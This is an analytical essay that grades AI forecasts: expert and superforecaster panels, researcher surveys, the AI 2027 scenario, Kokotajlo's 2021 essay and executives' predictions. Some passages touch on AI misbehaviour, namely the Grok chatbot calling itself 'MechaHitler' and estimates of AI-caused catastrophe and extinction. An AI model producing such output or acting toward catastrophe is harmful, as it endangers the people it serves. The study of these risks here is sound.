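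The rules did well partly because of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the 38 were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in two years, the no-change rule predicts that it won't happen and is almost always exactly right. A careful person who says 2% or 3% scores slightly worse whenever the disaster doesn't happen. This doesn't mean the rule forecasts disasters well, as the 2% and 20% forecasts in the first section showed.

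The rules have a more genuine advantage on quantities that change slowly. The amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air was already about 0.01 million tonnes a year when the tournament began, so predicting no change was correct. People had read about planned plants and adjusted upwards. In general, when a figure changes by a few per cent a year, last year's value plus the usual change leaves very little error to remove, and any adjustment a person makes has a good chance of adding error.

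The published comparison with the algorithms pools all 38 questions, including those on climate and nuclear weapons, so it doesn't show who was more accurate on AI. The algorithms probably wouldn't have done as well on the AI questions. The top MATH score rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022, just as the tournament was starting, and reached 69.6% a year later. A forecast of no change would have been 19 percentage points too low. Extending a straight line through the first two scores on the logit scale would have given about 95%, which is about 25 points too high. The benchmark was only a year old, and two scores are too few to estimate a trend reliably.

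Olympiad gold is even harder to forecast with a mechanical rule. No AI system had won one, so the no-change rule would have put the chance at or near zero, below even the superforecasters' 2.3%. A trend rule extends a series of past results, and there were no AI golds to form one. An analyst could have built a series from scores on easier competitions, but would have had to use judgment to decide that those scores predict gold and what score corresponds to it.

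So the tournament gives good evidence that a trend line is hard to beat on quantities that change slowly. It gives hardly any evidence about quantities that change quickly, which most of the AI questions people care about involve.

### A panel that answers every month

The XPT's participants stopped forecasting in 2022. In June 2025 the institute started the LEAP panel, a fixed group that gets new questions every month for three years. This lets the institute track how opinions change and score the forecasters as the questions resolve.

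For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wanted experts whom a government would consult, and invited highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy researchers. The panel had 339 experts, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. For most numerical questions, panelists gave a middle estimate, a low estimate that the outcome had a 25% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that it had a 25% chance of exceeding.

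Across the questions, the ranges let the researchers attribute 49% of the variation in the forecasts to individuals' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between individuals. You can't see either from the median alone. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. (The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one.)

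The computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, and the small differences between them were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters mostly agreed with these experts, but tended to expect slightly less progress where they differed. The public expected clearly less progress. The median forecast for the best FrontierMath score in 2030 was 75% among experts and 50% among the public.

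The computer scientists' forecasts did not differ clearly from the economists', though they should have if detailed knowledge of AI drove the forecasts. This suggests that most panelists used the same public information in much the same way. Pooling their forecasts therefore gains less from diversity than their range of professions would imply.

### What has happened to LEAP's forecasts

Todd scored the panel against events in October 2026 and concluded that experts had underestimated AI, but less than superforecasters and the public had. The table lists the forecasts whose outcomes are already known, with some results from the institute's own posts.

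| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, 2030 | 75% (experts) | 94% by September 2026, on the corrected test |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems, 2026 | 14% (experts) | at least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
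| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |

The forecasts failed most clearly on FrontierMath. Corrections to the test may account for part of the 94% score, but even the earlier adjustment to roughly 77% on the old version would mean that models passed the experts' figure for 2030 four years early. Only 23% of the experts had given a middle estimate of 90% or more for 2030.

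The forecasting error on LiveCodeBench Pro looks just as bad, but it may amount to only a few problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, and that GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost immediately. According to a reader's comment under the post, the hard section had only 15 problems, of which the four best earlier models had solved one each and GPT-5.2 solved five.

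With 15 problems, each one is worth almost seven points. A model with a 14% chance of solving any given problem would solve five or more about one time in 20. The question concerned the best score of any model, so every company that tried had its own chance of a lucky run. The panel's forecast would therefore have been a little low even if it had judged the models' ability correctly. But luck can't be the main reason the forecast was low. Todd gives the record at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems out of 15, and a model with a 14% chance on each problem would almost never solve eight.

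The forecast for the share of work assisted by AI was wrong for a different reason. Murphy and colleagues had shown the panel a starting value of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper, and the panelists expected it to double to 4%. The paper's later version gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1% for November 2024. If the 5.7% comes from a comparable measure, the share actually grew by about 40%, so the panel overestimated growth, and its forecast was too low only because its starting value was. The outdated revenue figure in AI Digest's survey caused a similar problem. In both cases, a better baseline would have improved accuracy more than better forecasters.

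The time-horizon forecast was out of date because Anthropic's Mythos model, which METR measured while people were still answering, had nearly reached the level the median expert expected for the end of the year.

Todd's comparison has a bias that doesn't come from the panel, and Dillon found the same bias in Metaculus questions about dates. A record score can only go up, so a 2030 forecast that is too low can be proved wrong at any time, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. Of the five forecasts in the table, only the one about work had reached its closing date by the time of the comparison, and its error came from the baseline. The other four can still support Todd's conclusion because they failed so early. Unbiased forecasters would sometimes see a 2026 figure beaten by July, but they shouldn't often see a 2030 figure beaten in 2026.

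There is less evidence for Todd's ranking of the groups than for the finding that all of their forecasts were too low. On the questions in the table where both figures are known, the experts and superforecasters nearly tie.

### What the panel changed in 2026

In the spring of 2026, the institute repeated one of its first questions, which it had asked nine months earlier. The question uses a scale that Nate Silver, a statistician and writer, devised to rank technologies by how much they change society. Credit cards are a 7, or a technology of the decade. Electricity is an 8, a technology of the century. Agriculture is a 9, and the rise of humans is a 10. Panelists assigned a probability to each level that AI might reach by 2040.

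Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. In 2025 superforecasters most often favoured "technology of the decade", and by 2026 they most often favoured "technology of the century". About three-quarters of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level.

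On some recent questions, superforecasters have expected faster AI progress than experts. They expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the experts did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes another case, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform superforecasters on the ForecastBench test by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Superforecasters no longer reliably expect less from AI than experts do, so a correction based on the XPT, such as raising their forecasts slightly, could now make those forecasts worse.

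The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If most panelists did agree by then, the median expert expected that agreement in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

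The experts' date of 2050 is conditional on the event happening at all, and they gave a 20% chance that it won't happen this century. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so by interpolation they think the event more likely than not by about 2057. This is approximate because the 80% and the dates are separate medians, which need not belong to the same person.

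The question is about what panelists will say, and the Forecasting Research Institute misreported the results of an earlier LEAP question with this design. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked people to forecast which one panelists would choose in 2030. It reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the experts' probability that the scenario would happen. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that a forecast of panelists' choices is different from the probability of the scenario itself. titotal published a full account of the error, and the institute revised its report.

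Two people can expect the same share of panelists to choose "rapid" for different reasons. One thinks there is a 23% chance of a world so obviously transformed that every panelist would choose "rapid", and that otherwise none would. The other is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed, with 23% of panelists choosing "rapid" and the rest something else. The first sees a serious chance of rapid progress and the second sees almost none, but a reader can't tell from the average answer which of them is typical.

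### What AI researchers said

The XPT and LEAP experts agreed to take part in long forecasting projects. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and at the end of 2024, the research group AI Impacts instead surveyed large numbers of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. These surveys are the closest thing to a poll of the profession.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach a list of milestones. Many of those estimates can now be checked. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50% as the group's estimate.

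Some of the dates were about right. The researchers expected AI to translate as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024, and language models could do that for the major languages by then. They expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series in about 2020, and in 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker. Other dates were too early. The researchers expected a robot that could fold laundry as fast as a shop employee in about 2022, but none existed by then.

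The researchers' predicted dates for writing and mathematics were too late. They expected that in 2026 an AI would write a high-school history essay good enough for a high grade, but GPT-4 earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in American history in early 2023. They expected AI to match the best human results on the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics competition, in about 2050. AI systems have already gone well past that level, and Todd reports that by October 2026 they had solved hundreds of open research problems.

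Experts in 2016 had no special reason to expect that language models would write essays and do mathematics before robots could fold clothes. Their knowledge of the methods of the time helped little once the methods changed, and averaging the forecasts of 352 researchers did not correct the error because the researchers shared it.

The surveys' dates for human-level AI also depend heavily on the wording of the questions. The 69-year gap mentioned earlier, between machines that outperform people at every task (2047) and the full automation of labour (2116), is strange because both questions were about what would be feasible, not when companies would adopt the machines. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a similar gap. AI Impacts also asked some people for the year by which the chance would reach a set level, such as 50%, and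 others for the chance within a set number of years. The second group's answers implied later dates.

The answers also changed a lot between surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. A 13-year revision in a single year suggests that the 2060 date had little basis.

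In an AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 researchers at the end of 2024, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054, according to Todd. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

If the solution holds, the median forecast of 2054 was 28 years too late. That error is less serious than it sounds, because a median leaves half the probability for earlier years. If a researcher thought the chance was the same every year, that median implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. Events given a 4% chance do happen, but several other events also suggested that forecasts were too late, and this forecast was less than two years old.

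The LEAP experts did somewhat better, giving a 60% chance by 2040, but they answered at least half a year later, and their question also counted substantial help from AI. Todd, who had expected more of AI than most of the panel on nearly every benchmark, gave only a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. Todd had thought there might be a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having a new idea.

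## How have experts' narratives and public predictions held up?

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected AI to start solving open mathematical problems as soon as it did. Todd reports that Schmidt predicted this in July 2025, and that Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises claims about AI, called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of such problems. Predictions like Schmidt's reach far more people than pooled forecasts or fitted curves do, but they come in interviews, essays and stories, usually without a probability or a rule for deciding whether they came true.

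### What a story can include

A fitted curve extends a pattern already in the data, and a pool combines forecasts on questions that someone has thought to ask. In a narrative forecast, an expert can describe how one event would cause the next, even if nothing similar has happened before.

Two of the best-known narratives come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay with a section for each year from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used much the same method for *AI 2027*. They wrote the whole scenario one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, then scrapped it and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a possible future, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

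Kokotajlo explains his 2021 reasoning in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Models could already predict text, so he thought the obvious next step was to train them to hold conversations. After that, developers could have them write notes to themselves while working towards an answer, and then have several copies check and direct one another. He predicted that in 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on running them for longer before they answered.

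Something close to that happened after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Ho and colleagues had fitted their trend line to earlier scores, so it couldn't have reflected the effect of such models.

A story can also connect abilities that benchmarks measure separately. In AI 2027, training a model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker, and its developer later keeps a stronger model to itself. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, an ability it described as a side effect of general gains in coding and reasoning, and gave access to only about 40 organisations. *AI 2027 Update* (2026) points out the parallel. It was published by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed a more cautious forecast to the AI 2027 project and whose forecasters had found the story far-fetched.

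Kokotajlo also values writing stories because it makes him think of new questions. He only thought to ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings, and whether companies would train them to deny having any, when he reached that part of the 2021 essay. Writing a scenario down can also reveal plot holes in a possibility that sounded reasonable, or show that one that sounded crazy requires only ordinary steps.

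### What the detail costs

Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Kokotajlo accepts this and says that anyone who tells a full story will get a lot of it wrong.

People tend to judge a detailed story as more likely than a single event within it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. A reader may therefore finish a good scenario more confident in its ending than any of its steps can justify.

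The other problem is that some predictions are too vague to grade easily. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy told a reporter that intelligent machines would take between five and 500 years, which hardly any outcome could contradict. Kokotajlo wrote in his 2021 essay that in 2022 "the hype is building", and a grader has to decide what would make that false. FutureSearch has the same trouble with AI 2027, since nobody can measure how many details of a story were right or how close the others came.

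A writer can avoid some of this by attaching probabilities to specific tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) does so in five areas, including video games and mathematics. In each area, it gives AI about an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should do about five of the ten tasks.

### How the makers of AI 2027 graded it

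In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the five people who wrote AI 2027, graded its predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been compared with the scenario. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast.

The table gives some of the predictions, including later ones that other people have checked.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
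|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| AI finds serious security flaws by itself | early 2027 | April 2026 |
| China merges its main AI projects | mid-2026 | no sign by August 2026 |
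| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified were at 72% when the scenario came out, so they rose by only a fifth as much as it predicted. Respondents to AI Digest's survey similarly overestimated progress on this benchmark. The scenario was much more accurate than the survey's pooled forecast on revenue. Its figure for OpenAI was about 10% too low, while the survey's median for three companies combined was about half the actual total.

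The overall pace depends on how the graders average the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them into categories such as benchmarks, revenue and computing power, then averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Taken individually, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own scenario, so it is somewhat reassuring that they chose the method that made it look worse.

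In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%. For the August grading they dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so their SWE-bench prediction, which had missed badly, no longer counted. The new range is therefore not quite comparable to the earlier 65%. Their biggest error was now about public opinion. They had expected AI to become more prominent in people's minds, but the survey they used to check showed no change.

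Most of the written descriptions held up too. The scenario had companies advertising AI agents as personal assistants that struggled to win users, while specialised coding agents quietly changed how programmers worked, and both happened. But some of the descriptions were easy to get right. Companies already had written rules for their models' behaviour when the scenario came out, as Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge. The scenario also claimed that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them, which was harder to grade. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of users' prompts, and the graders couldn't decide whether that counted.

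### The disputed speed-up

The most disputed number is how much AI speeds up research on AI software, because the second half of AI 2027 depends on it. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts noted that Lifland and Kokotajlo had scored this measure at only 17%, and took that to mean the speed-up was about a sixth of what they had predicted.

Both replied in the comments that this was a misreading. Their lower estimate for early 2025 had moved the whole line down without changing its slope much. Suppose they first thought AI made research 1.3 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 1.5 times as fast a year later. If they now think the speedup went from 1.1 to 1.3, it grew as much as predicted but has only just reached their original estimate for early 2025. Even so, Lifland described the 17% as progress being 17% slower than predicted, which isn't how Kokotajlo explained it. Such an argument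 is hard to settle when the measure is, in Lifland's words, "an educated guess".

In November 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing to calculate that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their quantitative model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. On this measure, the 2025 scenario came closer than the much more careful 2026 model, but the comparison rests on a single, very uncertain estimate.

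The episode also casts doubt on how the graders converted a pace into a date. AI 2027 has AI taking over coding in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The method assumes that one multiplier applies to the rest of the scenario. But the events of 2027 depend mainly on AI speeding up its own development, and estimates of that speedup went from far behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months.

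### What other people found

Several outsiders have also checked AI 2027. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) concluded that AI agents were behind schedule. That autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything predicted to happen by August had happened by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress had taken six months, about 83% of the predicted pace, though the writer noted that these predictions were the easiest to verify.

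The largest outside check on AI 2027's predictions is *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which is run by one person. By April 2026 it listed 53 predictions, of which 14 had come true, 3 were ahead of schedule, 10 were on track and 4 were behind. The other 22 were either only starting to show or not yet testable. So 51% of all the predictions had come true or were at least on schedule, or 87% of the 31 with a clear verdict. *AI 2027 Tracker* also found that predictions about security risks and government were coming true earlier than those about capability.

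A tally of correct predictions can include loose matches. In AI 2027, the US government draws close to the leading AI company, and later the people who worry most about safety lose their jobs or influence. The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused some of its terms, the Pentagon declared the whole company a supply-chain risk, and a federal judge then blocked the designation. FutureSearch counts this as a striking parallel. A stricter grader could call it a miss, because the government turned against a leading company instead of moving closer to it.

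### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title AI 2027 to mean that its writers expected superhuman AI in 2027. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been the single year they considered most likely and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

The most likely year in a forecast can be well before the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 16% to 2028, 12% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and the remaining 42% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen then, and the median is 2030. Forecasts of a new technology often have a similar early peak and long tail, since the technology can't arrive before today but could take many decades.

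Telling a story one step at a time makes the date even earlier. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time and a 20% chance of a six-month delay. Each stage will most likely finish on time, so a story that picks the most likely event at every step has no delays. But the most likely number of delays is two, which adds a year, and the chance of having none is the same 11% as before.

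In a comment on the post *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of the AI 2027 scenario's writers said it had been at roughly his 80th percentile for how fast things might go, meaning he saw about an 80% chance that reality would be slower. Progress at 65–90% of the scenario's pace is about what he should have expected, so it is weak evidence against his forecast. It does count against reading the scenario as a middle estimate. The site still introduces the scenario as "our best guess", and most readers probably haven't seen the comment.

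### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay has a longer record, because more of it has come due. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marked each one as right, partly right or wrong. (The post's own totals contain an adding mistake, which the table corrects.)

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
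| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of the essay's predictions that were right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. One correct prediction was that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to pay back the cost of training within about a year, which few people expected in 2021. The grader thought that the technical predictions were more accurate than those about society, and that the essay's predictions about AI were, if anything, too modest.

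One person made these judgments in about an hour, mostly from intuition, and changed several after talking to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. Some judgments are arguable. For example, the grader marked the prediction that hype would start to fade in 2024 as clearly off, while a commenter thought it was exactly right.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, said that Kokotajlo "got it all right" in his essay, then listed some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but Kokotajlo had predicted mid-2024. An AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, but he had predicted 2025.

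Kokotajlo told Collier about bigger misses. He expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage mostly got worse. He also expected AI-made propaganda to split the public so deeply that by 2026 liberals and conservatives would use separate internets. He had extrapolated from the politics of 2021, when many conservatives resented how technology companies moderated speech, but several companies then changed sides. Finally, he thought developers would get useful agents by training language models on games, but they trained the models on mathematics, code and web research instead.

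In that last miss, he was right about when agents would arrive but wrong about how. The essay was therefore useful to readers who wanted the date, but anyone who had invested in game-playing AI because of it would have done badly.

Another widely read narrative, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the race to superintelligence, has had a more mixed reception. A two-year scorecard, *Situational Awareness*, found three of its main claims on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. *How did Leo do?*, written in early 2026, called revenue the clearest miss, since Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, so whether the forecast missed depends on whether it was for one company or for the industry.

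### Company leaders and sceptics

Heads of AI companies have commercial reasons to promise a lot, and their boldest claims have often failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026 five had been resolved, and only one of those had come true. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made that prediction in a bet with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, saying that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

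The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The verdicts on the other two depend heavily on the grader. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger lists this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase refutes the advice but doesn't show whether the software read scans better than radiologists.

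The fourth miss is a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI 2027 contained nearly the same claim, that AI systems would work more like employees in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that claim fairly accurate.

Todd's assessment of company leaders was more favorable than the ledger's. He found that they were the main group that expected too much over the past 18 months, but only slightly. What they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. This is compatible with the ledger's four misses out of five, because the ledger records whether something happened by the deadline, while Todd looked at how late it was. Amodei's 90% forecast could therefore be a miss in the ledger and still be useful by Todd's measure.

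If Todd's rule also applied to longer forecasts, it would give a rough way to interpret them. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. Multiplying those two years by one to three gives a date between 2027 and 2031. However, the rule comes from short forecasts and may not hold over years.

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tried to make Anthropic's prediction falsifiable. Redwood gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had defined its terms better and said what should happen along the way. Redwood also thought the prediction was unlikely to come true. The deadline is now only months away.

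Sceptics are harder to score because many of their claims, such as "language models are inherently limited", have no date. *My AI Predictions for 2027* is an exception, since its claims can be checked at the end of that year. It predicts that AI won't outperform most programmers, speed up software projects substantially, or take many jobs outside a few fields. It also predicts that AI won't produce important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. If mathematics counts as science, the hundreds of solved mathematical problems have already refuted this. The jobs prediction looks sound so far, since Todd finds no large effect on employment or economic growth yet.

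The AI 2027 co-author who replied to that list agreed with most of it as a middle forecast. The two sides sound much further apart in public because the scenario describes one fast path, while sceptics describe a typical one.

Those who doubted Musk's or Altman's predictions at the start of 2025 were also right, according to the ledger. But doubting deadlines has been much safer than doubting AI's abilities. Marcus called one ability "pure fantasy" and was proved wrong in little more than a year.

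### Earlier waves of optimism

In November 2026, many prominent forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier at about the same time. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected many of the revisions, including one by Christiano, who had bet against the Olympiad gold and now expected very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz notes that people were responding to METR's report on Anthropic. Because the forecasters were reacting to the same report, their new dates are closer to one piece of evidence than to many independent ones.

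Muehlhauser (2016) checked the common claim that AI researchers have always been too optimistic, reading histories of the field for Open Philanthropy and tracing famous predictions to their sources. He found one clear period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took 40. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders.

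Some of the best-known quotations are also unreliable. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person within eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Simon did write in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face.

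The forecasts in the one survey from the period were more cautious than its reputation suggests. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists predicted in 1972 when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. The first two groups were wrong, but the largest group's answer was still possible in 2022.

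Experts were badly overoptimistic about AI once, then cautious for a long time. That history is a reason to be careful about today's forecasts, but a much weaker one than a string of false alarms would be. Muehlhauser guessed that he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's early criticism of AI persuasive at the time, but acknowledged that, with hindsight, he couldn't be confident of it.

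Another old complaint is that human-level AI is always 20 years away. *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 dated predictions and found that more than a third placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were hard to distinguish from non-experts'. A date 20 years away is close enough to matter but far enough off that the forecaster is unlikely to face much embarrassment.

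For over a decade, the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that major advances in machine intelligence were roughly two decades away. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away. In 1962 he expected an explosion in machine intelligence in 1978, 16 years later, and in 1970 he put the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine at around 1994, 24 years later.

Recent forecasts haven't kept the event a fixed number of years away. The scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay puts typical expert dates at around 2060 six years ago and around 2033 in early 2026, though the definitions vary. If the distance had stayed fixed, the date would have moved six years later, but it moved about 27 years earlier. This suggests that forecasters are responding to evidence, but it doesn't show that they are responding by the right amount. The AI 2027 team moved its dates later during 2025 and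 earlier again in early 2026, while FutureSearch moved only from 2032 to 2031.

### Which predictions get graded

People grade the narratives they remember, and they tend to remember the ones that came true. Suppose 100 people each publish a story with ten important claims, each with a 30% chance of being right. About one of the 100 will get seven or more right by luck, and people will reread that story five years later. Claims within a story tend to succeed or fail together, which makes lucky stories more common than this calculation implies.

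The 2021 essay is vulnerable to this problem. Nobody has scored the other forecasts posted that year, so 19 right out of 35 is the result for one essay by one unusually good forecaster, not the average for narrative forecasting.

AI 2027 is a somewhat fairer test because people began checking it within months, before anybody could know how it would turn out. It was also Kokotajlo's second attempt, so the success of his 2021 essay was not a complete accident. His 41st place among 413 people in AI Digest's survey for 2025 is further evidence of this. Everyone in the survey answered the same questions, and he did well but not exceptionally.

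AI Forecast Ledger has the opposite bias. The most prominent predictions are often the most extreme, and extreme predictions usually fail, so its success rate of one in five probably understates how accurate public forecasters are.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, avoids both problems by publishing predictions each year and grading all of them the next. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, its writers count 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. That 48% success rate is a little below the 54% for Kokotajlo's essay, and Kokotajlo's record is more impressive because the essay looked up to three years ahead rather than one. The report's writers grade themselves, and they advise readers to be suspicious of the partly right verdicts. In their most recent batch, two predictions were right, five partly right and three wrong.

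Neither rate is much evidence of skill without a record of how hard the predictions were, because a person who predicts that next year's models will score higher than this year's can be right every time. The grader of the 2021 essay rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5 and found that all the clear misses had gone beyond what experts already agreed on.

Kokotajlo and colleagues offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios to AI 2027. We would learn more about narrative forecasting in general from grading every entry for accuracy, including the dull ones, than from another review of AI 2027.

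## Can a forecasting record tell us whose estimate of catastrophe to trust?

The predictions graded so far concern what AI can do, how much money it makes and how fast it improves. Nobody can grade forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has happened. Anyone deciding whose estimate to believe has to use indirect evidence, mainly how each forecaster did on other questions.

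### What superforecasters and experts estimated

The XPT asked about a catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and about extinction, in which AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
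|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Four months of paid debate hardly changed this gap. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if the participants had been calmly weighing the evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

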